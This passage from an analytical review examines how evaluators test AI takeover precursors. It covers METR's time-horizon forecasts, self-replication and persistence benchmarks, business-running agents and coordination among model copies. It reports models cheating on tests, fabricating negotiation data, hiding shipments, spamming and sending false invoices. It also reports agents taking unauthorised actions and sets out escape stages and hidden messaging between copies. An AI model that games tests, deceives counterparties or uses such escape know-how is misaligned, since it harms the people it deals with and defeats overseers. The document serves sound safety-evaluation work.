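METR was less concerned with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with what OpenAI might build next, since both precursors could appear in an unreleased model. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range as its worst case, which gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. It believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also stay below 20 hours, and argued that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either precursor.

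For AI research, METR pointed out that such a model would still fail more than half the time at tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Real work would probably go worse, because agents tend to do better on benchmarks than in messy settings. METR cites agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It had also run a randomised trial with experienced software developers, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2025). The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools made them faster.

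METR's most specific point is that the time needed to check an AI's work limits how much it can speed up research. If reading and correcting an AI's code takes a researcher 15% of the time that writing it would, the researcher becomes at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires the researcher's work to take less than 10% of the original time, and METR thought that checking alone would take more than that in at least some areas.

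METR argued that rogue agents trying to replicate would have to avoid fraud teams and the police while running complicated operations. This would take far more reliability than METR expected from a model that still failed many day-long software tasks.

### Where the 20 hours come from

The 20-hour figure is the top of a forecast. METR asked how high horizons might go in six months, allowed a generous margin, and judged that the result fell short of both precursors. It did not estimate the horizon at which either precursor would begin, so the argument doesn't establish whether a model with a 25-hour horizon is dangerous. Some of the support for the figure is confidential, because OpenAI gave METR information about its assumptions that METR could not publish.

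The case that 20 hours is too low is fairly good for AI research but weak for replication. The point about checking links the measure to the tenfold speed-up through a mechanism that people can examine. Its weakness is that the amount of checking depends on the company as well as the model. A developer that stops reading most of its AI's code could work much faster without any improvement in the AI, at least until the mistakes slow it down.

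For replication, nothing similar connects hours of software work to the steps an escaped agent must take. The suite does not measure whether a model can pass an identity check or keep a fraudulent account open. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. If *β* stayed at about 0.8, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete a little over a third of 40-hour tasks. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the agent when an attempt fails.

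### The suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's measurements soon became much less stable. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The same increase would have raised the worst-case projection from 13 hours 25 minutes to almost 21 hours. This calculation is crude because the new suite also changed the estimated growth rate, but it shows how little room there was below the 20-hour line. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of them.

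Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Almost all the difference came from the RE-Bench problems in AI research, where the model did unusually well. METR thinks those scores are legitimate. If so, the average across the suite understated the model's skill at the kind of work that the first precursor concerns.

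By then the best models could do all but a few of the tasks in the enlarged suite, which METR described as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. No task was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, with a confidence interval for the last figure of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates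 robust.

None of this shows that the forecast for April was wrong. Using its standard method, METR measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below the projected worst case even though the test took place two months later. But the test suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so it could hardly have shown whether an OpenAI model had passed 20 hours.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. So about a year after METR's argument, the best models could finish tasks that take a person more than 20 hours.

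Takeover risk may still be low, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion. METR had already started to rely on other evidence. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged the model probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks, partly because progress seemed to be on trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied on the trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Both judgements may well be correct, but they depend more on what the developers chose to share.

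The question had also changed, since full automation is a higher bar than a tenfold speed-up. In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and objected that the company overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

### Measuring research automation directly

Evaluators can also study AI research directly instead of using time horizons. So far, their results depend greatly on which part of the research they examine.

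Models do well on research problems with a clear target, such as those in RE-Bench. METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts on four of these problems, while the previous version, Opus 4.5, succeeded in half or fewer.

AI models do worse when they have to decide what is worth pursuing. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models on tasks that included designing new AI evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

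None of these tests measures how much faster people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8x speed-up. However, the pilot compared two AIs, while the precursor concerns how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

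The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

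METR's tenfold threshold applies to the speed of researchers, whereas the Anthropic estimate of about two applies to the speed of progress, so comparing them does not show that Anthropic is a fifth of the way to METR's precursor. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so researchers who worked ten times as fast might produce much less than ten times the progress. For the same reason, if the speed of progress has doubled, researchers could already be far more than twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about computing power as a bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later.

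The finding also affects how far trends can be trusted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's November 2025 argument assumed that past growth rates would continue, and automated research is one of the more likely reasons they might not. METR still considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models low, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

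### Ways round both precursors

The first premise, that takeover risk is low without a precursor, fits the seven accounts in the table, but METR offers little argument for it. METR says it chose the two precursors because either would make takeover significantly more plausible. That is a reason to worry about a model that has either one, but concluding that risk is low for a model with neither also requires a reason to think takeover could not happen in some other way.

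Sabotage is the clearest alternative. In *Catastrophic sabotage*, a model corrupts the experiments that should reveal its own misalignment. It doesn't need to speed up research tenfold, and it doesn't need to copy itself, since its developer has put it to work on those experiments. METR acknowledges that AI systems might sabotage AI developers or other institutions that rely heavily on agents, and that this could make it harder to deal with takeover risk later. It assessed sabotage in its report on GPT-5 but not in the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer.

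The first premise may still hold, because the takeover itself could come later, from more capable models that did have a precursor. But the premise would then be much less useful as a warning, because the safety research evaluators were relying on might already be corrupt by the time they detected the precursor.

Gradual disempowerment also requires neither precursor. People could hand over one job after another to AI systems that never replicate and that speed up AI research only moderately. METR's report explicitly excludes risks from widespread use in society.

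The second premise has a different problem, which is that the gap between models' benchmark results and their real-world performance varies with the kind of work. METR treats its software benchmark as an upper limit because models usually do worse in the real world, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Evidence that the gap varies comes from a January 2026 note, in which one of the METR researchers behind the measure explained that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

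That pattern is reassuring about an escaped agent that has to find its way through unfamiliar websites. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is also reassuring, since it concludes that agents are much weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries than at projects where progress is easy to check. But an upper limit has to hold for every skill a pathway uses. Writing a persuasive fraudulent email takes minutes, and a model could do it better than any human without this affecting its software horizon. The benchmark is a safe limit only if software is what models do best, or if their other strengths aren't enough for a takeover.

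### Can a general measure replace detailed pathways?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a general version of these objections in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argue that a reassuring evaluation rests on assumptions that evaluators often leave unstated, including that the threat models cover every serious danger, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make developers state and defend them, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

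METR does better than most on the first half of that demand. It acknowledges that there may be paths to takeover it hasn't covered, and it lists the OpenAI claims it took on trust, including that the company had done nothing to suppress the model's relevant capabilities. It also made some effort to draw out the model's abilities by allowing 32 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, its highest limit at the time, and it found that OpenAI's own agent software produced worse results than METR's. But it did not independently verify OpenAI's claims, and it still assumes that its two threat models are complete.

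A good reply to the charge of incompleteness is that a complete list is unnecessary when a system's general capability is low enough. One version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes on the enlarged suite. A system like that cannot run a secret operation lasting months, even one that nobody has thought of. Tests built from individual steps, such as RepliBench, can only rule out routes that need the steps their designers included, whereas a general measure is also evidence against routes that nobody has described.

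The reply weakens as the ceiling rises, because someone then has to say how much ability the easiest pathway requires, and can only find out by examining particular pathways. Some may require little. Putting a subtle bug into an experiment that a model is already running might take a person an afternoon, which is close to the time horizon GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had in November 2025. If so, the general ceiling was never low enough to rule out sabotage, even when it ruled out an independent population of rogue agents.

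Once models saturate the suite, it no longer gives an upper limit on what they can do, and the reply fails altogether. METR's new suite provides a limit again for now. But a time horizon of a working week may be long enough for many of the individual steps in the escape scenarios, so evaluators can no longer dismiss those steps as a group and have to test whether models can carry them out.

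## Acquiring resources, self-copying and staying in operation

An AI that leaves its developer's computers has to find somewhere else to run, pay for it and stay there. METR counts this combination of skills as one of its two precursors to takeover. It involves four abilities that people often lump together as "self-replication":

- Resource acquisition means obtaining the money, computing power and accounts that an AI needs to operate. An agent that earns $200 and rents a server with it has acquired resources, even if it never copies itself.
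- Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weights to a place that its developer does not control. If an agent uploads its weights to a private storage account, it has exfiltrated them, but no copy is running yet.
- Replication onto new computers means installing a model on another machine, along with the software it needs, and getting the copy to work.
- Persistence means keeping access to computers despite attempts to remove the system. A copy that runs until the hosting company closes its account the next morning has replicated but hasn't persisted.

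An AI can do some of these things without the others. For example, a model can replicate without exfiltrating its weights if they are open, meaning that anyone can download them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025, so having to steal weights is a real obstacle only for the newest closed models, and only until an open model of similar ability appears.

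An agent could also copy just its scaffold, instructions and notes to a new machine and keep using the model through the developer's paid service. This takes much less skill than copying the weights, but the developer can stop it by closing the account.

A model could also rebuild itself instead of copying a file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it can copy itself only as an agent with access to the file that contains them. Otherwise it has to write a program that designs and trains its offspring. The paper tests this mostly on tiny models (10,000 to 1.2 million parameters). An escaped frontier model would have little reason to try it, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one.

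### What the UK institute's suite found

RepliBench, AISI's replication suite, has separate tasks for the stages of self-replication. AISI has published success rates for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. On those 11, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with over 60% for the two best models of summer 2025.

The low scores for the last two stages, replication and persistence, are more reassuring than the average, because an agent that has money and a server but no working copy of itself has not escaped. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in order and undetected.

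No newer RepliBench results appear to be public, and those from 2025 are badly out of date, given how much time horizons have grown since. Current models almost certainly score above 60%. It would be much more useful to know whether they are still weak at the last two stages, since that weakness was the main reason to think replication would fail.

### Why stage scores do not give a probability

An agent's chance of replicating depends on how many attempts it gets, as well as on its scores at each stage. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages has about a 13% chance of completing all four in one attempt. If it can start again from the beginning and make up to ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰, or about 75%.

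So the same scores can make replication look unlikely or likely, depending on how many attempts the agent gets. Other assumptions change the answer just as much:

| Assumption | Chance of completing all four stages |
|---|---|
| 60% at each stage, one attempt | 13% |
| 60% at each stage, ten independent attempts | 75% |
| 60% at each stage, ten attempts that all succeed or all fail together | 13% |
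| 60% at each stage, up to three tries at each stage | 77% |
| 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%, one attempt | 6% |
| 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%, ten independent attempts | 49% |

The last two rows use invented scores that still average 60% but follow the pattern AISI reported, with strong early stages and weak late ones. If the stages are independent, an agent with a given average score is most likely to complete every stage when its scores are all equal. Multiplying the average by itself therefore overstates that chance for an agent with uneven scores.

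The stages are probably not independent. An agent that plans well will tend to do well at every stage, which makes complete success more likely than 13%. But the way an agent gets through one stage can make the next one harder. If it gets money by fraud, for instance, investigators may already be looking for it by the time it needs to keep a server. Without assuming independence, four scores of 60% are compatible with any overall chance from zero to 60%. The chance would be 60% if the same attempts succeeded at every stage, and zero if every attempt failed at some stage, which is possible because the four 40% failure rates add up to more than 100%.

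Attempts may not be independent either, because a model often makes the same mistake each time it meets the same obstacle. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks. If failures are that systematic, ten attempts are little more likely to produce a success than one. Failed attempts may also alert people and use up the agent's money. On the other hand, an agent that loses one server may not have to earn its money again. If it can repeat just the stage that failed, three tries at each stage improve its chance of success about as much as ten complete restarts.

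A further problem, which no assumption about independence can fix, is that testers choose the conditions in which a test of one stage starts. When evaluators test persistence, they can give the agent a suitable machine and a working copy. A real agent would start that stage with whatever it had obtained, which might be a cheap server too small for its weights, in an account that had already attracted suspicion. The test score measures the chance of success from a good starting position, but the calculation requires the chance from the agent's actual starting position.

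To estimate a probability, an evaluator would have to test the stages together, or at least measure how success at each stage depends on what happened earlier. The scores would still apply only to simplified tasks, but the evaluator wouldn't have to guess how to combine them.

### Other tests of self-copying

Two studies from Fudan University, published in 2024 and 2025, are probably the best-known evidence that AI can replicate. The title of the 2024 study includes the claim that frontier systems "have surpassed the self-replicating red line". According to Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) in *SOCK*, the studies reported that AI agents could create a separate, working copy of themselves on an accessible device without human help. Some also avoided shutdown, or produced copies that made further copies.

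Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Raizada and colleagues object that such experiments often leave out persistence and understate obstacles such as the cost of computing power and the limited amount of text a model can process at once. They also say that other researchers cannot easily rerun the experiments on new models.

The Fudan systems crossed a red line if the line is defined as making a working copy without help. The studies provide little evidence that they crossed one defined as surviving outside human control, because an agent that already has access to its weights and a suitable device does not have to steal the weights or buy a machine. The Fudan researchers could therefore report success when AISI still found models weak at replication, since copying a model to a device within easy reach is a different task from installing it on a machine the agent has just obtained.

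SOCK is Raizada and colleagues' own attempt at a standard test. It defines six levels of replication, from copying a file to managing copies across many systems, and six levels of persistence. Its five tasks cover only the lower levels. An agent has to copy its own code, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, arrange for a program to restart on a schedule, and copy its code into a neighbouring environment on the same network. Eight models each attempted the five tasks, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded.

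Those passes are weaker evidence of replication than the benchmark's purpose suggests. A model can pass two of the tasks without copying anything, because a harmless command or script counts in place of a copy of the agent. When the agent runs on a closed model such as GPT-5, "its own code" can only mean the scaffold, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. SOCK also doesn't test buying computing power, which Raizada and colleagues consider central to the higher levels of persistence but too complex to simulate.

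The scoring makes the results even harder to interpret. For each task, SOCK multiplies together factors for success, speed, stealth and quality of reasoning, and reduces the result if the agent uses too much memory or processing power. A failed attempt can still earn partial credit. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one or two scores near zero lower it sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but scored 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two and tied for first place with 52.76.

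Raizada and colleagues explain that the score measures efficiency. Efficiency would matter if defenders were trying to find the copy quickly, but SOCK's monitor only observes and records. In those conditions a slow, wasteful copy is as good as a fast one, and the number of tasks passed is the better measure of danger.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tests more of the sequence in one go. The agent receives a single instruction to break into a target server and set up a working model and its agent software there, with no further help. The researchers record milestones, including whether the agent finds the model's files, whether it copies the weights across, and whether the new copy responds to requests. This avoids much of the problem with stage scores, because the agent has to begin each stage with what it achieved in the one before. The test also covers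 a route that needs no money, since the agent takes computing power instead of buying it.

However, the agents that ran on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than their own. They showed that they could start a new AI system on a machine they had broken into, but the difference matters for an escape scenario because the new system may be less capable than the agent and may not share its aims. The agents that ran on open-weight models are a closer analogy, since their own weights were available to copy.

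### Replication inside a combined score

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of replication results. It tests 13 models on 29 tasks and combines the results into one loss-of-control score. The replication task has 35 items, which cover finding the agent's files, retrieving weights, copying files between machines, and getting a copy to run locally or remotely. The paper combines the success rates on these items into an estimate of the model's ability to replicate. The items don't include earning money, buying computing power or resisting removal.

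The overall score is the product of three factors:

*LoC* = *M* × *C* × *E*

*M* is misaligned motive, *C* is harmful capability and *E* is evasion of monitoring, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues multiply them because they think loss of control requires all three, so a very low score on any one should make the product low. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors, but they take averages within each one. *C* is the average of scores for autonomy, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Replication is half of the autonomy score, with software engineering as the other half, so it makes up one sixth of *C*. If a model scored zero on replication and 0.7 on everything else, *C* would fall only from 0.7 to about 0.58, and the total would fall by a sixth. For a pathway that depends on escape,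 the total should fall to zero. The reasoning for multiplying the three factors applies equally to the steps of an escape, but a general score cannot reflect this because other pathways don't need replication.

Huang and colleagues checked their score against outcomes, which is rare in this field. They built 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective, and counted a failure when the model achieved the objective without a monitoring model catching it. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. This supports using the combined score to rank models in simulations, but it isn't evidence about replication in particular, because the other 28 tasks could account for the whole correlation.

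### Earning money

Most of these replication tests provide little evidence about whether AI can earn money, but a rogue AI population would need a steady income unless it stole all its computing power. The closest evidence comes from tests in which AI agents run businesses. Researchers designed most of these to find out whether AI can do useful commercial work, so they are indirect evidence about takeover, but they last much longer than a typical RepliBench task and some use real money.

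The main simulated test is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that studies autonomous businesses. In it, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs also runs a real-money version, described in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Another company, Bottleneck Labs, ran two smaller experiments with real money, which it reports in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026).

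| Test | Starting money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500, simulated | One simulated year | Best model finished with $15,515 on average by September 2026 |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350, real | 24 hours | No new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each, real | 72 hours | No revenue |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 per business, real | 77 hours | 12 sales, and all 15 businesses lost money |

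Vending-Bench 2 tests whether a model can stay organised while running a vending machine business for a simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, keep the machine stocked and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best models use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning, and the record score has risen by about $822 a month.

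Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in September, less than the earlier Opus 5. In November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model recognised the test and remembered details from a paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its guesses were partly right, since the benchmark includes such difficulties on purpose. But a low score from a model that thinks its customers are fake is poor evidence of how it would treat real ones.

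Some models made their simulated money dishonestly. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A rogue agent could use the same methods, but real suppliers could stop delivering, warn other companies or call the police.

The real-money results are much worse. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Make Me a Million-Bench, in which three models each started five businesses at the end of November 2026. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could create other agents to help them, but no human was allowed to help. Ranking by profit over such a short period mostly rewards caution. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average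 loss of $89 per business, helped by spending only $65 per business on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon lost about $256.

Models may still be able to earn money. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours. A rogue agent would also ignore two of the rules, which required easy refunds and banned contacting strangers to sell to them. Many small businesses find their first customers by contacting strangers.

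Bottleneck Labs imposed fewer restrictions, but its seven agents still earned nothing. Most of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them so much unwanted email that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that email providers blocked it, and it then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. This was the closest any of these tests came to exposing an agent to real abuse prevention. The providers' ordinary defences stopped one of Qwen's methods, but it soon found another. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have paid.

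Costs may be more informative than revenue, because an agent on its own must earn more than it costs to run, and these tests do not require that. The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing over three days, or roughly $130 per agent per day, and Bottleneck Labs paid for it. The best average result on Vending-Bench 2 amounts to a profit of about $41 a day, though these figures come from different models and workloads, and computing prices keep falling. For a population that is supposed to grow, the margin between income and running costs matters most. An evaluator could calculate this margin for Vending-Bench, since Andon Labs publishes the cost of each run separately from the balance.

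Agents that deal with people also have to resist manipulation. In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to let Claude run real vending machines. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that one machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock. A later café experiment in Stockholm went better, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But Andon Labs signed the café's lease and gave the agent its budget, so the experiment skipped the steps that an AI without an owner would find hardest.

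### What nobody has tested

These tests leave three large gaps, all of which concern opponents or time.

None of these tests measures whether an agent can keep earning money while professionals try to stop it. RepliBench includes a simplified identity check, and Bottleneck Labs' agents ran into automatic filters. Neither resembles a bank's fraud department, which can freeze an account, ask for more documents and share what it learns with other banks. An agent might pass an identity check nine times out of ten and still lose everything it had earned the first time an investigator connected its accounts. A relevant test would measure how much money the agent still controlled after several months, but no published test reports anything similar.

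Persistence tests have a similar gap. Existing tasks measure whether a program keeps running after its parent process ends, or whether an agent can maintain its access to a machine. In the threat models, people are trying to find and remove the agent. They can disconnect machines, reinstall software, change passwords and study one captured copy to find the rest. A more realistic test would put an agent in a large closed network and give a team of defenders several weeks to remove it. The result would depend on the defenders' skill as well as the agent's, as persistence does in practice, so evaluators would have to describe the team and repeat the test with a better one. This would make it harder to give each model a single score.

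Existing evaluations also do little to test whether agents can adapt over months. Vending-Bench simulates a year, but in a world with fixed rules. Real companies would change their checks in response to the first wave of rogue agents, and a method that worked at first might fail within a few months. An agent would have to notice this and find another method. Its model would also become outdated, so a population of agents that could not improve or replace their models would compete with newer AI systems working for the defenders.

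### Limits on realistic tests

Some of these gaps exist because the obvious experiments would be illegal or harmful. To find out whether an agent can deceive a real bank, evaluators would have to let it try, and they could be responsible for the fraud. Testing whether an agent can steal computing power from a company raises the same problem. Releasing a program designed to copy itself and resist removal would be worse, because the evaluators might be unable to stop it.

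Even milder tests burden people who never agreed to take part. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 spam emails. Andon Labs' rules on refunds and on contacting strangers protect the public better, but such rules also make a test less like the real threat, because they forbid some of the behaviour that would make a rogue agent dangerous.

AISI faced this trade-off in 2026. It had given agents open internet access during a hacking test because, it said, it wanted to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most testing around the start of October. It now controls internet access more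 tightly, monitors tests as they run, and has reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions are justified, but an agent with restricted internet access has fewer ways to find money or machines.

Evaluators could solve part of the problem by getting a company's consent. Companies already pay security firms to attack their systems, and a cloud provider or bank could similarly let evaluators test an agent against its fraud team. The company would knowingly accept the losses, and the team would not need to know which accounts belonged to the agent. Such a test would be lawful, much more realistic than a mock website, and informative for both sides. But it would cover only one company at a time, whereas a rogue agent that failed at one could move on to the next.

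## Coordination among AI systems

Replication tests measure whether an agent can make a working copy of itself. Most takeover accounts also need the copies to act together afterwards, which is a different ability. Coordination means that several agents choose actions that fit together to produce a result. It takes four forms in the accounts, and evaluators would have to test each of them differently:

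- Division of labour means that copies of one model split up a job and share their results. Karnofsky's account, METR's rogue replication model and *AI 2027* all depend on it.
- Tacit coordination means that copies act together without communicating. *Catastrophic sabotage* requires it and calls it consistency.
- Collusion means that different models cooperate at someone else's expense. *AI 2027* needs it for the deal between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. The website TakeOverBench also has a collusion scenario, though it lists no measure of coordination for it.
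- Recruitment means that AI systems organise human helpers. The AIs in Karnofsky's account and in Yudkowsky and Soares' story both do this.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

Suppose each copy of a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a security barrier. An evaluator who tested one copy would almost certainly see it fail. If 1,000 copies tried independently and shared what they found, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Having more copies can also make a secret plan more likely to be exposed. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, the same calculation gives about a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will report it.

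Both figures assume independence, but copies of one model tend to fail in the same places and may all join a plan or all refuse. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. In its model, that number can level off even as more agents are added.

Agents also influence each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) introduced a way of cheating into 12 networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In teams of the same size that had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so a test of isolated agents would probably have missed the problem. On a second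 problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the effect depends on the task.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that a group of agents can have capabilities or goals that no member has. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that single-agent evaluations cannot predict such effects. That is a little too strong, since an evaluator can use one agent's success rate to calculate the benefit of many independent attempts. But a test of one agent provides no evidence on whether copies of it will share their findings, follow each other's instructions or adopt each other's bad behavior.

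### Agreement without communication

Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the main station because it stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models also find focal points, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

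*CI* = Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of players and *mⱼ* is the number who choose option *j*. If ten players split evenly between two options, the index is 44%.

The models agreed with each other more than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help, and models from the same family agreed more than a mixed group did. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from similarity rather than skill at coordinating. That similarity could still help copies of the same model coordinate.

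Similarity is a disadvantage when the copies need to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. Each copy knew the others were the same model but could not communicate with them. The scale ran from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 matching a standard game-theoretic baseline for players who cannot coordinate.

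In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the baseline in almost every type. But several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice, and they have no basis for deciding which one should choose differently. Scores also fell sharply in games between teams of two or three agents with three options each. The researchers ran the team games only on open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, because running frontier models would have cost too much, so these results are weak evidence about today's best models.

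Nobody loses when the copies succeed at these games, so the tests measure coordination without any conflict with human interests. The games are also easier than the task in *Catastrophic sabotage* because the copies all see the same question or payoff table. Copies working across a company or a government would each see different documents and would have to judge separately when to act.

### Hidden messages between copies

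Copies of a model that cannot talk openly might hide signals in ordinary text. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested this in *For Your Eyes Only* with a guessing game. One copy, the sender, is given two words and told which is the secret target, then writes a description of each. A second copy, the receiver, reads the descriptions and tries to identify the target. The sender then repeats the exercise with the other word as the target. The two rounds count as a success only if the receiver is right both times, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

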